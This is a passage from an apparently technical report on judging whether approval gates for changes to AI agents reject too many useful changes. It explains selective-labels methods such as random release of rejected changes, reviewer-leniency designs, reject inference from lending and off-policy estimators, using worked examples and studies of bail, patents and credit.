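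The closest experiment with AI agents is a simulation by He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Execution Utility*. Their gate decides whether running an agent on a task with a particular bundle of skills is likely to be worth the cost, rather than judging changes. When a gate like this skips a run, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded. But the researchers had logged results for 288 runs, 94 of which had achieved something, so they could hide the results of the skipped runs and reveal a random share.

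They measured how often the gate ranked a useful run above a useless one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Share of skipped runs carried out anyway | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7% |
| 5% | 58.2% |
| 10% | 59.1% |
| 20% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 67.4% |
| 100% | 74.5% |

Without random runs, the gate was barely better than guessing. Doing 5% of the skipped runs recovered about an eighth of the accuracy lost to missing outcomes, and doing 20% recovered about a quarter. The steady rise is encouraging, but scores varied by 6 to 10 points depending on the test tasks, so the differences between neighbouring rows may be noise. The figures also don't account for the resources used by the extra runs, which the gate is meant to save.

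The small gain from 5% doesn't mean that 5% is too little in general, because each test used only about 86 runs. If the gate skipped two thirds of them, releasing 5% of those would add only about three results. A gate that rejects thousands of changes would get far more results from the same percentage. The gate's published learning rule also gives every result equal weight, whereas Stripe would have counted each of those three runs 20 times.

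### Reverse holdouts

Many developers already run reverse holdouts, which resemble random release but test approved changes instead of rejected ones. The developer releases an approved change to everyone except a small random group of users, who stay on the old version for a few months. Comparing the two groups shows whether the change is an improvement and whether the improvement lasts.

A reverse holdout measures *Y* only for approved changes (*A* = 1). In the 1,000-change example, a developer who ran reverse holdouts on all 100 of the strict gate's approvals would confirm that they are worth 1.75 units each on average and that five of them are harmful. The developer would learn nothing about the 305 beneficial changes that the gate rejected, however many users were held back. A staged rollout, in which an approved change reaches 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, has the same limit.

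In the South African experiment, by contrast, the lender gave rejected applicants a second chance but never refused anyone who qualified. Karlan and Zinman could therefore measure what the extra loans did for borrowers, but not what ordinary loans did. A developer that wants to know the value of both its approvals and its rejections needs both kinds of experiment.

### Harm to users, interacting changes and late effects

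Random release deliberately gives users changes that a reviewer thought were bad. The loan applicants had at least asked for a loan, but nobody who uses an AI system asked for an edit that its developer rejected. Staged exposure limits the harm. If each released change reaches only 5% of users, the 45 releases in the example do about 3 units of harm instead of 59. Measuring each change on fewer users adds noise, but much of it averages out across many changes. The developer could also restrict the experiment to informed volunteers, but they may use the system differently from everyone else.

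Rolling back harmful changes reduces the damage further, but the developer has to keep those changes in the count or the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose 15 of the 45 released changes are beneficial and 30 are harmful, and engineers roll back 20 of the harmful ones within days. If the developer analyses only the 25 changes that ran for the full period, 15 of which are beneficial, it would estimate that 60% of the released changes are beneficial, when the true share is a third.

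Random release suits gates that handle many small changes that engineers can easily undo. It doesn't help much with the largest decisions, because a company that considers a few new models a year would need decades to collect a useful sample, and the harm from one bad release could outweigh the benefit of the whole experiment.

The weighting also assumes that the changes don't affect one another. Manapat pointed out that this assumption fails for payments, because a fraudster whose card fails will try it again. Letting through one attempt in ten would muddle the result, so Manapat advised releasing or blocking the whole checkout session. If a developer releases several rejected edits to the same users, it won't know which one caused a change in performance. It can give each edit to a different random group, but that won't show how the edits would work together.

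For a self-improving agent, the equivalent of a checkout session is an entire run. The developer could start 40 copies of the agent, assign 20 at random to a looser gate, and compare the two groups after 30 rounds. But each run would count as only one observation, so 40 runs might be too few to detect anything but a large difference.

Some effects take a long time to appear. Stripe waited about 60 days for cardholders to report fraud before it trusted its data. Karlan and Zinman looked at borrowers' credit scores up to 27 months later, in case the loans had trapped people in debt, and found no sign of it. An edit to an agent's memory might save time for weeks before an outdated entry starts to cause mistakes. Short trials and quick rollbacks protect users, but they end observation before such effects can appear. One compromise is to leave a few released changes running for months with a small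 group of users and compare that group with users who stay on the version in place when the trial began.

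## Comparing reviewers of different strictness

Releasing rejected changes at random gives users changes that no reviewer thought good enough. A developer whose reviewers differ in strictness can learn some of the same information more safely. If the team assigns proposals to reviewers without regard to content, every reviewer gets a similar mix. The lenient reviewers will then approve some changes that stricter colleagues would have rejected, and the developer can see how those changes turn out.

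Reviewers can differ greatly in strictness. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who were randomly assigned convicted defendants. The harshest judge imprisoned 57.7% of their defendants, and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%. The 1932 study also describes an experiment in which more than a hundred mathematics teachers marked the same exam and gave it marks from 28 to 92. At least 136 studies have since used differences between reviewers to measure the effects of decisions in areas such as bail, foster care, patents and medical treatment.

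### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which tests a proposed rule on the approvals of the most lenient reviewer. For example, a team that assigns code changes to its reviewers at random could use contraction to test whether a model that scores changes for risk would do better than the reviewers.

1. Find the most lenient reviewer. This one approved 80 of 100 changes, and 12 of the 80 failed.
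2. Have the model rank those 80 changes by risk.
3. Drop the 20 that the model rates riskiest. Eight of them had failed.
4. Count what remains, which is 60 approvals and 4 failures per 100 proposals.
5. Compare this with a human reviewer who approved 60 of 100. Suppose 9 of that reviewer's approvals failed.

Out of 100 proposals, the model and the stricter reviewer each approve 60. The model approves five fewer changes that fail, and so five more that work (56 against 51). The developer doesn't have to guess any missing outcomes, because the lenient reviewer approved every change that the model keeps.

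The lenient reviewer's results also put an upper limit on the stricter reviewer's recall. At least about 68 of every 100 proposals work, since the lenient reviewer approved that many good ones. The stricter reviewer approved 51, for a recall of at most 75%.

Contraction can't test a rule that approves more than 80% of proposals, because outcomes are known only for the changes the lenient reviewer approved. It also tests the model only on the changes left after that reviewer has rejected 20. On its own, the model might approve five of those 20 in place of five that it kept here. If all five failed, the model could have as many as nine failures instead of four and would lose its lead.

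A gap of five failures could also be luck when each reviewer has handled only 100 changes. Each would need to review about 380 for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.

### Bail decisions in New York City

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the same idea to the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss a court date, and sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. To keep the groups comparable, they ranked each judge only against others who worked in the same borough, in the same month and on the same day of the week.

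The researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and compared two ways of jailing more people. One used the stricter judges' actual jailing rates and results. The other was to jail the defendants whom the model rated riskiest. Using the model's ratings could match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates with about half as many extra people jailed.

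The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model made all the decisions. The model could have cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The 41.9% is a net reduction, not the share of jailed defendants who were harmless, because the model would also have jailed some risky people whom the judges let go.

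The evidence for these figures is weaker than the evidence from comparing groups of judges. The simulation covers every defendant, including people whom even lenient judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records.

A judge who does worse than a model at predicting missed court dates may still have had good reasons for each decision, such as unrecorded information or a different view of what matters. Ashesh Rambachan later examined the New York decisions with a method that allows for this possibility. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Other judges may make such mistakes too, but the data can't rule out a good explanation for their decisions.

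Some reviewers may also know things that a model doesn't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. A developer that replaced all its reviewers with a model because the model did better on average would lose the few reviewers who do better than the model.

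### Reviewer assignment as an instrument

A developer that has no new rule to test may still want to know whether its strict reviewers should approve more. Economists answer this kind of question by treating the choice of reviewer as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, explain the method with the example of patent examiners. With two reviewers, the estimate is the difference in their results divided by the difference in their approval rates:

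$$\frac{E[Y A \mid \text{looser}] - E[Y A \mid \text{strict}]}{P(A=1 \mid \text{looser}) - P(A=1 \mid \text{strict})}$$

Suppose the two gates in the 1,000-change example are two reviewers, and a computer randomly assigns each proposal to one of them. The strict reviewer approves 10% of proposals and adds 0.175 units of value per proposal reviewed. The looser one approves 30% and adds 0.375. The estimate is the difference in value divided by the difference in approval rates, which is 0.2 / 0.2, or +1 unit per change. This equals the average value of the 200 marginal changes. The calculation has no missing outcomes because rejected changes count as zero.

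The estimate applies only to changes whose approval depends on who reviews them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues emphasise that the method gives no information about cases every reviewer would treat alike.

### Checking that the comparison is fair

The estimate is right only if both reviewers get comparable proposals. On most software teams they don't, because people review the code they know best. An engineer in charge of payments may look strict only because changes to payment code are riskier. Chyn and colleagues give similar examples from the courts, where some judges specialise in certain cases or sit only at certain times.

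The US patent office comes closer to random assignment. Each application goes to a group of examiners who specialise in its technology. Many groups then choose the examiner by the last digit of the application's serial number, or give the next application to whoever is free. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore compare examiners only within the same group and year.

They also checked whether lenient and strict examiners had received similar applications. In a sample of 32,514 first applications from startups, seven of eight characteristics fixed before the review, including whether the company already had venture capital, had no significant link with leniency. A software team could run the same check on the size of each change, its author and its automatic test scores. A clear imbalance would show that the assignment wasn't random, but similar records wouldn't prove that the changes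 were alike in ways nobody recorded.

The comparison also requires that reviewers affect the outcome only by approving or rejecting. A bail judge who also decides whether a defendant gets a court-appointed lawyer breaks this condition, and code reviewers often break it by asking for revisions. If the lenient reviewer gives the best advice, that reviewer's approved changes will do better, and the developer will wrongly attribute the improvement to the lower threshold.

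*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) argues that this condition holds automatically under selective labels, because the recorded outcome of an approved case is its true outcome. That makes sense for a loan officer who can't change the applicant, but not for a reviewer who improves the code. During the experiment, the developer could ask reviewers only to approve or reject the code as submitted. It could also check past records to see whether strict and lenient reviewers differed in how long they took or how many edits they requested.

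The last condition, called monotonicity, is that the looser reviewer would approve everything the stricter one approves. In effect, all reviewers must rank changes in the same order and differ only in their threshold for approval. This is a strong assumption. Patent examiners, for example, may disagree about whether novelty or usefulness matters more. Reviewers also differ in skill, which accounts for about 40% of the variation in leniency among radiologists, according to research that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite.

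The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the looser reviewer approves 250 changes that the strict one rejects, worth 50 units in total, but rejects 50 that the strict one approves, worth 95. The looser reviewer approves 200 more changes overall and adds 45 fewer units, so the formula gives −0.225 per change. The extra approvals seem to have done harm, although those 250 changes were worth +0.2 on average. The developer would still be right that the strict reviewer adds more value overall, since that comparison doesn't depend on monotonicity, but would miss the best option, which is to approve every change that either reviewer approves.

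When there are many reviewers, a weaker condition is enough, which *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2019) calls average monotonicity. For each change, the reviewers who would approve it must be more lenient on average than those who would reject it. Occasional disagreements in the wrong direction then don't seriously distort the estimates. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of courts where several judges hear the same case, which found that judges often break the strict condition, but not by enough to distort the estimates much.

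One way to test monotonicity is to compare the results of two reviewers with the same approval rate. If they rank changes alike, they approve the same kinds of change and should get the same results. The human reviewer and the model in the contraction example would fail this test, because both approve 60% of proposals but one has nine failures and the other four.

Frandsen and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test and applied it to bail decisions in Miami. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more sensitive test, which rejected the method's assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession cases in another set of bail records. Neither test can identify which assumption failed, because the same pattern can appear when cases aren't randomly assigned or when reviewers affect the outcome in ways other than through their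 decision.

Software teams have a simpler option than most courts, because they can show the same changes to two reviewers and count how often the stricter one approves something the looser one rejects.

### How many changes the comparison needs

With the reviewers in the 1,000-change example, the developer would need about 330 proposals per reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting that the looser one adds more value. This assumes that the developer can measure the value of each approved change exactly. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 units, the number rises to about 1,600 per reviewer.

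The number of proposals needed also depends heavily on how much the reviewers differ in strictness. Suppose the looser reviewer approves 15% of proposals instead of 30%, and the extra changes are still worth 1 unit each on average. Even with exact measurements, the developer would need about 3,200 proposals per reviewer, because the two reviewers would decide differently on only one proposal in 20. A team whose reviewers all have similar standards will learn very little this way, and might do better to give some of them a lower threshold on purpose.

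Comparing AI reviewers takes fewer proposals because every reviewer can judge every change. The developer can run a strict and a looser AI reviewer on each proposal, record both verdicts, and choose at random which one counts. In the example, the reviewers agree on 800 of 1,000 proposals, which the developer can ignore. Of the 200 on which they disagree, about 100 go into use, and the average value of those 100 is +1 unit, give or take 0.4. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, this design needs about 310 proposals, compared with 660 when each reviewer sees only half of them. The developer can also see directly whether the looser reviewer ever rejects something that the stricter one approves, and users never receive a change that both reviewers rejected.

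Having every human reviewer read every change is too expensive, so a company is more likely to have dozens of reviewers who each handle a few changes. This makes leniency hard to measure. If a reviewer has handled only five changes, approving one more of them raises that reviewer's approval rate by 20 percentage points. An unusually good change therefore makes its reviewer look more lenient, and the estimate keeps some of the bias that the method is supposed to remove.

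The remedy is to measure the reviewer's leniency separately for each change, using only the other changes that reviewer handled. Chyn and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 judges and 100 cases per judge. Even when the judges barely differed in leniency, the corrected method rejected the true answer no more often than it should. The standard method rejected it far too often. In their own study of bail, Chyn and colleagues kept only judges with at least 200 cases.

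Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend a version of the correction called UJIVE, which also works when the researcher must compare reviewers within many small groups, such as one project in one month. When they reanalysed the patent data, the standard method gave margins of error three to four times smaller than UJIVE's. They attribute the smaller margins to a flaw in the standard method, not to greater precision.

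The team also has to count how many random assignments it made. If one reviewer takes every change that arrives during a shift, the team is randomly assigning reviewers to shifts. A thousand changes reviewed over 20 shifts then provide much less evidence than a thousand changes each assigned at random.

### Changes that every reviewer rejects

The two reviewers in the example agree on rejecting 700 of the 1,000 changes, including 145 that would have improved the system. Comparing the reviewers reveals nothing about those 145, because the method measures only differences between them. If the looser reviewer left and the replacement was as strict as the remaining one, the comparison would show no difference. The developer might conclude that strict review was losing no beneficial changes, although the team would now be rejecting 305 of them for every 1,000 changes reviewed.

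Chen and colleagues prove that random assignment isn't enough to work out the success rate of all proposals, and they give the extra condition needed. Under that condition, the formula above would also give the share of all proposals that are beneficial. In the example, beneficial approvals make up 9.5% of the strict reviewer's proposals and 25.5% of the looser one's. Dividing this 16-point difference by the 20-point difference in approval rates gives 80%. This is the correct success rate for the marginal changes, but only 40% of all proposals are beneficial.

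The condition holds if, for example, switching from the strict reviewer to the looser one raises every change's chance of approval by the same amount, good or bad. Here, the switch raises a beneficial change's chance from 24% to 64%, but a harmful change's chance only from about 1% to 7.5%. Any competent reviewer will create a gap like this by using information that the records lack. Chen and colleagues call the condition very strong and often implausible.

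Without it, the comparison still gives a range. The looser reviewer's approvals show that at least 25.5% of proposals are beneficial, so the strict reviewer's recall can't be above 37% (its true value is 24%). But the looser reviewer's recall could still be 100%, because nobody more lenient has approved a beneficial proposal that this reviewer rejected.

A range can be more useful than a precise answer based on a doubtful assumption. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, simulated ten loan officers who each received applications at random, and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers rejected. They then trained models to predict repayment. Models trained to do well across the whole range of possible answers were more accurate than models trained on a single estimate, even when the assumption behind that estimate was true. The researchers suggest this is because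 the single estimate is one noisy number divided by another.

Another approach is to assume that reviewers are right when they all agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* fills in missing outcomes by counting a case as a failure if experts consistently reject it. This may be reasonable when a change obviously breaks the system. In the example, though, this method would count 145 beneficial changes as harmful.

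Shared strictness is a particular risk with AI reviewers. A developer could build several reviewers from one model by giving each a different threshold for the same score, and they would satisfy monotonicity. But if the model gives low scores to a class of good changes, such as unfamiliar designs, all of the reviewers may reject them. Reviewers built on different models are more likely to disagree about such changes, but they are also less likely to rank changes in the same order.

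A developer can roughly estimate the value of changes that even its most lenient reviewer rejects from how quickly the value of extra approvals falls. In the example, the first 100 changes are worth an average of 1.75 units each and the next 200 an average of 1 unit each. If the value kept falling in a straight line, it would reach zero at an approval rate of about 40%, so the developer could try a reviewer who approves 35% or 40% of proposals. The same line puts the average value of the 700 changes that every reviewer rejected at −1.25 units, but the true average is −1.96. The line can therefore help the developer choose the next threshold to try, but it can't replace releasing some of those 700 changes at random.

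## Estimating from the records alone

Many developers have never re-tested or released a rejected change, and don't assign proposals to reviewers at random. But they do have a log of every proposal, the gate's decisions, and the results of the changes that went into use. Lenders have spent decades trying to estimate from similar records whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The gains from these methods have usually been small, because every method relies on an assumption about the rejected cases that the records can't confirm.

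### Reject inference in lending

Lenders call this kind of estimation reject inference. In one version, extrapolation, the lender trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to label each rejected applicant as a good or bad risk, and trains a second model on everyone. The second model's labels for rejected applicants all come from the first model, so the two usually end up much the same.

Reweighting gives approved applicants weights like those used in random release. The lender estimates the chances of approval by sorting similar applicants into bands and counting how many it approved in each. This works if approved and rejected applicants in the same band would have repaid equally often.

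The Heckman selection model, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, allows for unrecorded information. The idea is that a change that passes review when everything in the records counts against it probably had something unrecorded in its favour. The model has one equation for approval and another for value, and estimates the correlation ρ between the parts that the equations leave unexplained. For approved changes,

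$$E[Y \mid X, A=1] = f(X) + \rho\,\sigma\,\lambda(e(X))$$

Here *f*(*X*) is the average value of all proposals with those features, and σ is the spread in value that the features don't explain. λ is the average unrecorded advantage of a change that passed with approval probability *e*(*X*). If these advantages follow a bell curve, λ is about 1.75 standard deviations for a change with a 10% chance of approval and 0.2 for one with a 90% chance. If changes that passed despite a low chance of approval turn out better than their features suggest, ρ is positive, and the model lowers its estimates for rejected changes.

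The Heckman model also needs a recorded factor that affects approval but not value, such as how busy the reviewers were that week. Without one, the estimate of ρ depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curves.

Checking these methods requires outcomes for rejected applicants. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used data from a lender that had accepted virtually everyone who applied during part of 1997. This let them simulate a stricter lender, hide the outcomes of the applicants it would have rejected, and test how well each method performed. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, added a version of the Heckman model for yes-or-no outcomes. The table gives the results when only the safest-looking fifth of applicants counted as approved.

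| Method | Applicants classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Approved applicants only | 70.2% |
| Extrapolation | 69.8% |
| Reweighting | 69.8% |
| Heckman-type model | 69.8% |
| Approved applicants only, plus the true share of good risks | 72.6% |
| All applicants, with no outcomes hidden | 73.7% |

None of the three methods helped. Even full information about the rejected applicants would have added only 3.5 points, and about two thirds of that gain came from knowing just the share of all applicants who would repay. So a developer might learn more from a small random release, which measures the corresponding share directly, than from any amount of modelling.

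The model trained on approved applicants also looked far more accurate than it was. It classified 89.3% of approved applicants correctly, 19 percentage points more than for applicants as a whole.

Reweighting failed because too few approved applicants resembled the rejected ones. Banasik and Crook show that 167 approved applicants had to represent 5,157 rejected ones. About 90% of the 167 repaid, but only 61% of the rejected applicants did. The Heckman-type model failed because its estimate of ρ was about −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, so it made almost no correction.

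Kozodoi and colleagues got somewhat better results with Monedo's randomly approved loans. They measured how often a model ranked a good borrower above a bad one. A model that ignored rejected applicants did so 79.8% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a Heckman model and 80.4% for reweighting. Their own method reached 81.7%. It labels only rejected applicants who aren't too different from approved ones and whom a simple model classifies with confidence. Labelling every rejected applicant as a bad risk cut the figure to 66.8%.

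In their simulations, the Heckman model did better than their own method once staff overrode the lender's score in more than a fifth of cases. Code reviewers probably rely on their own judgement at least that often, so the model may suit human approval gates better than it suits automated lenders.

*Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, by Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, used American credit bureau records and found that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affects the accuracy of forecasts. This may conflict less than it seems with findings that rejected applicants matter little, since a model can rank applicants well and still misjudge how many of them will default. But *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that if approval depended on unrecorded information, reject inference relies entirely on expert judgement, and nobody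 can test whether the model is appropriate.

### Three estimators of a gate's value

Lenders mostly use reject inference to build a better model for future decisions. A developer who wants to know what a different gate would have been worth needs off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. It has three standard estimators. In the formulas, *a*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the gate under study would approve change *i*, *A*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the actual gate approved it, and the sums cover all proposals.

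The outcome model predicts the value of each change from the results of similar approved changes, and adds up the predictions for everything the new gate would approve:

$$\hat{T}_{\text{model}} = \sum_i a_i\,\hat{m}(X_i)$$

Inverse probability weighting uses only actual results, and divides each by the estimated chance that the old gate would approve a change like it:

$$\hat{T}_{\text{weight}} = \sum_i \frac{a_i A_i Y_i}{\hat{e}(X_i)}$$

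This is the formula for random release, except that the developer has to estimate the probabilities from past decisions. The doubly robust estimator starts with the predictions and uses the weighted results to correct them:

$$\hat{T}_{\text{both}} = \sum_i a_i\left[\hat{m}(X_i) + \frac{A_i}{\hat{e}(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat{m}(X_i)\big)\right]$$

The outcome model needs accurate predictions, weighting needs accurate approval probabilities, and the doubly robust estimator needs only one or the other. All three assume that the records contain everything that affected both the approval decision and the change's value. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator also need overlap, meaning that every kind of change had some chance of approval. Without overlap, the outcome model has to extrapolate.

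Suppose a gate has handled 20 proposals. Ten were prompt edits worth +2 units each, and the gate approved eight of them. The other ten were code edits worth −1 unit each, and the gate approved two. Approving all 20 would have been worth 10 units. The table shows what each estimator gives if the developer forgets to distinguish prompt edits from code edits, either when predicting values (so every prediction is 1.4, the average value of the approved edits) or when estimating approval probabilities (so every probability is 50%).

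| Where the developer ignores the type of edit | Outcome model | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Predictions | 28 | 10 | 10 |
| Probabilities | 10 | 28 | 10 |
| Both | 28 | 28 | 28 |

In the second row, the predictions add up to 28. The approved prompt edits beat their predictions by 0.6 each and the approved code edits fell short by 2.4 each. Weighting these errors gives 8 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 6 and 2 × −2.4 / 0.2 = −24, which brings the doubly robust estimate back to 10.

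Suppose the reviewers had unrecorded reasons to reject the other eight code edits, each of which would have lost 3 units instead of 1. Approving everything would then have lost 6 units. But the records would be the same, so all three estimators would still give 10 at best.

The doubly robust estimator can also do badly on real data. Kozodoi and colleagues used several methods to predict what share of a new model's approved loans would go bad. The typical error was 3.6 percentage points when they ignored rejected applicants, 3.2 with weighting, and 11.7 with a doubly robust estimator adapted to lending. They blame the adaptation and the difficulty of predicting well from Monedo's 2,409 recorded features.

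A different method cut the error to 1.3 points. It takes each rejected applicant's probability of default from an existing credit score, draws an outcome at random with that probability, and averages the results over many draws. Its accuracy depends on the quality of the score. Monedo automated its approvals, so its score probably reflected nearly everything the company knew about each applicant. Human reviewers could provide a similar score by recording, with each rejection, how likely they think the change was to help.

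### Why a fixed threshold defeats these estimators

Suppose the strict gate in the 1,000-change example is an automatic test that approves every change scoring above a fixed threshold and rejects the rest. The approval probability is then 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Overlap fails, and weights for the rejected changes can't be computed because that would mean dividing by zero.

Software can hide the problem by fitting a smooth curve to past decisions, which gives a tiny positive probability instead of zero and lets the calculation run. But there are no approved changes below the threshold to weight, so the formula adds nothing for that group. An outcome model that predicts the average for every change will value each rejected change at +1.75. The doubly robust estimator gives the same answer because its correction uses only approved changes, and their errors cancel out.

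| Gate under study | True value | Weighting | Outcome model and doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser gate | 375 | 175 | 525 |
| Approve everything | −1,000 | 175 | 1,750 |

Estimation is also difficult when a gate comes close to applying a fixed threshold. Chang and Wiens explain that sharp criteria for ordering medical tests leave gaps in the data, and that weighted estimates become unstable as the probability of testing approaches zero. Their method repeatedly fills in the missing outcomes with its latest predictions, but it can't learn about patients whom doctors never test.

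The Heckman model doesn't help either, because it relies on surprising approvals, and a gate that follows its rule exactly produces none. Banasik and Crook call it a paradox that knowing exactly how the lender decided makes both reweighting and the Heckman model useless. A developer with a consistent, well-documented gate can therefore learn less from its records than one with slightly erratic reviewers.

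The developer can still draw conclusions about changes just below the threshold. If changes that barely passed are worth +1 each on average, changes that barely failed are probably worth about the same, so loosening the gate slightly would probably produce a net gain. This reasoning becomes less reliable the further below the threshold a change scored.

Noise in the gate's test can also help with the estimate. A change with a low *score* has no chance of approval, but a change with a low *true value* can still pass by luck, and a good one can fail. A developer who knows how noisy the test is can calculate the chance of approval for any true value. For example, the paired test on 200 tasks described earlier has about a 29% chance of approving an edit that fixes 9% of tasks and breaks 6%. If later measurements show that 29 approved edits were of this kind, the gate probably rejected about 71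 others like them.

This requires accurate measurements of the approved edits on fresh tasks. It also works badly for harmful edits. The same test approves an edit that makes the agent 3 points worse only 0.3% of the time, so a single lucky approval would be counted as more than 300 proposals.

### Features that reviewers never saw

Chu and colleagues let the chance of approval depend on the value of the change itself, so they don't have to assume that the records contain everything the reviewers knew. To estimate that dependence, they need a shadow variable, a recorded feature that helps predict a change's value but is unrelated to the decision once that value is accounted for. An automatic test might qualify if it runs on every proposal and reviewers never see the result.

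A simplified version of the method works for the strict gate in the 1,000-change example. Suppose 76 of its 95 beneficial approvals (80%) passed the hidden test, as did one of its five harmful approvals (20%). If the test is a valid shadow variable, the same pass rates apply to rejected changes. The developer finds that 363 of the 900 rejected changes passed. If *n* of them are beneficial, then

$$0.8\,n + 0.2\,(900 - n) = 363$$

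so *n* is 305, which is correct. But the 20% pass rate comes from only five changes. If two of the five had happened to pass instead of one, the estimate would have been about 8, and if none had passed, it would have been about 454.

The full method uses the data more efficiently, but still assumes that every change had an approval probability strictly between 0 and 1, whatever its features and true value. A fixed threshold on a recorded score violates this assumption. So does a reviewer who never approves a harmful change, because the developer then can't learn how such changes perform on the hidden test.

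The hidden test result may not be a valid shadow variable. If the test and the reviewers both penalise untidy code that works, the result is related to the decision for reasons other than the change's value.

In simulations where reviewers had private information, the doubly robust estimator was about 0.3 units too high on average with 2,000 cases, while the new method was off by less than 0.03. But the new method is noisier. With 1,000 cases, its typical error was larger than the doubly robust estimator's for two of the three decision rules tested, and for one of those rules it was 0.80 against 0.44. A developer with only a few hundred proposals may be better off with the doubly robust estimator, despite its bias.

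Chu and colleagues also tried their method on the records of 42,777 customers of a lending app, using each customer's number of social connections as the shadow variable. The approval rule it produced scored best, but the researchers had no outcomes for rejected customers, so they scored every rule with their own estimator.

### Agreement among experts

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* also addresses missing overlap, by trusting reviewers when they all agree. The method takes their verdict as the outcome wherever the estimated chance of approval is below 5%. The remaining cases all have some chance of approval, so the developer can weight them as usual.

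Most logs contain only one reviewer's decision on each change, so the developer can't see directly whether reviewers agree. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) infer agreement in three steps.

1. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions.
2. They calculate how much each expert's past decisions influence each prediction.
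3. If the model is confident and its prediction doesn't depend on just one or a few experts, they take the experts' decision as the outcome. Otherwise they use the recorded outcome.

They tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline. The usual outcome in the records was whether the authorities later removed the child from the home. This misses at-risk children whom social workers could help in other ways. Learning from the experts made the model significantly more precise on cases that staff considered high-risk but that this outcome didn't capture.

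The method fails when experts share a mistaken belief. Suppose a team's reviewers all learned from an older model that short system prompts make an agent unreliable, and they reject 60 proposals to shorten the prompt. A newer model handles short prompts well, so 40 of the 60 would have helped. The method labels all 60 as harmful, and assigns especially high confidence to those labels because no reviewer disagreed. If the gate approved 60 other beneficial changes and rejected no other beneficial ones, its recall appears to be 100% but is actually 60%.

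De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may come from shared errors or prejudices and that the records alone can't rule this out. They suggest comparing how often the method gives a certain label to different demographic groups. A developer could compare coding agents or types of edit in the same way, but a difference wouldn't prove that the reviewers were wrong. Re-testing a few of the unanimous rejections would give better evidence.

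### Bounds

A developer who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still calculate a range for the total value of the rejected changes. In the 1,000-change example, every change gains 2 units or loses 3, so the 900 changes that the strict gate rejected are worth between −2,700 and +1,800. The true figure is −1,175. The range is wide because the gate rejected so many changes. For the looser gate, which rejected 700, the range is −2,100 to +1,400.

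A range can sometimes settle a question even when it rests on no assumptions. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the best combinations of accuracy and fairness an algorithm can achieve when some outcomes are missing. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can show that an existing algorithm falls short of these combinations whatever the missing outcomes are, and construct one that is more accurate for both groups of people and no less fair.

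Similar reasoning applies to gates. Suppose reviewers approved 80 of 100 small prompt edits, 72 of which were beneficial, and the developer is considering an automatic rule that would reject all such edits. Even if all 20 rejected edits were harmful, approving all 100 would gain 72 × 2 − 28 × 3 = 60 units, so the rule would be a mistake. The developer can't tell whether approving all 100 would be better than keeping the reviewers, because the 20 rejected edits together could be worth anything from −60 to +40 units.

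At the other extreme, Liu and colleagues get a single answer by assuming overlap and no relevant unrecorded information. The limits that Rambachan and colleagues place on the gap between approved and rejected cases offer a middle course. In one version, the limit is a pair of multipliers:

$$\underline{\Gamma}\,P(Y>0 \mid X, A=1) \;\le\; P(Y>0 \mid X, A=0) \;\le\; \overline{\Gamma}\,P(Y>0 \mid X, A=1)$$

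If both multipliers are 1, unrecorded information makes no difference. If they are 0.25 and 0.5, rejected changes are between a quarter and half as likely to be beneficial as approved ones with the same records. The table applies several limits to the strict gate, where 95% of approved changes were beneficial.

| Rejected changes are... | Beneficial rejections | Total value of rejections | Recall |
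|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 0 to 900 | −2,700 to +1,800 | 10% to 100% |
| At least a quarter as likely to be beneficial, and no more likely | 214 to 855 | −1,631 to +1,575 | 10% to 31% |
| Between a quarter and half as likely | 214 to 428 | −1,631 to −563 | 18% to 31% |
| Equally likely | 855 | +1,575 | 10% |

The third row is enough to show that approving everything would be worse than keeping the strict gate. The last row gives the same precise but badly wrong answer as the earlier simple model.

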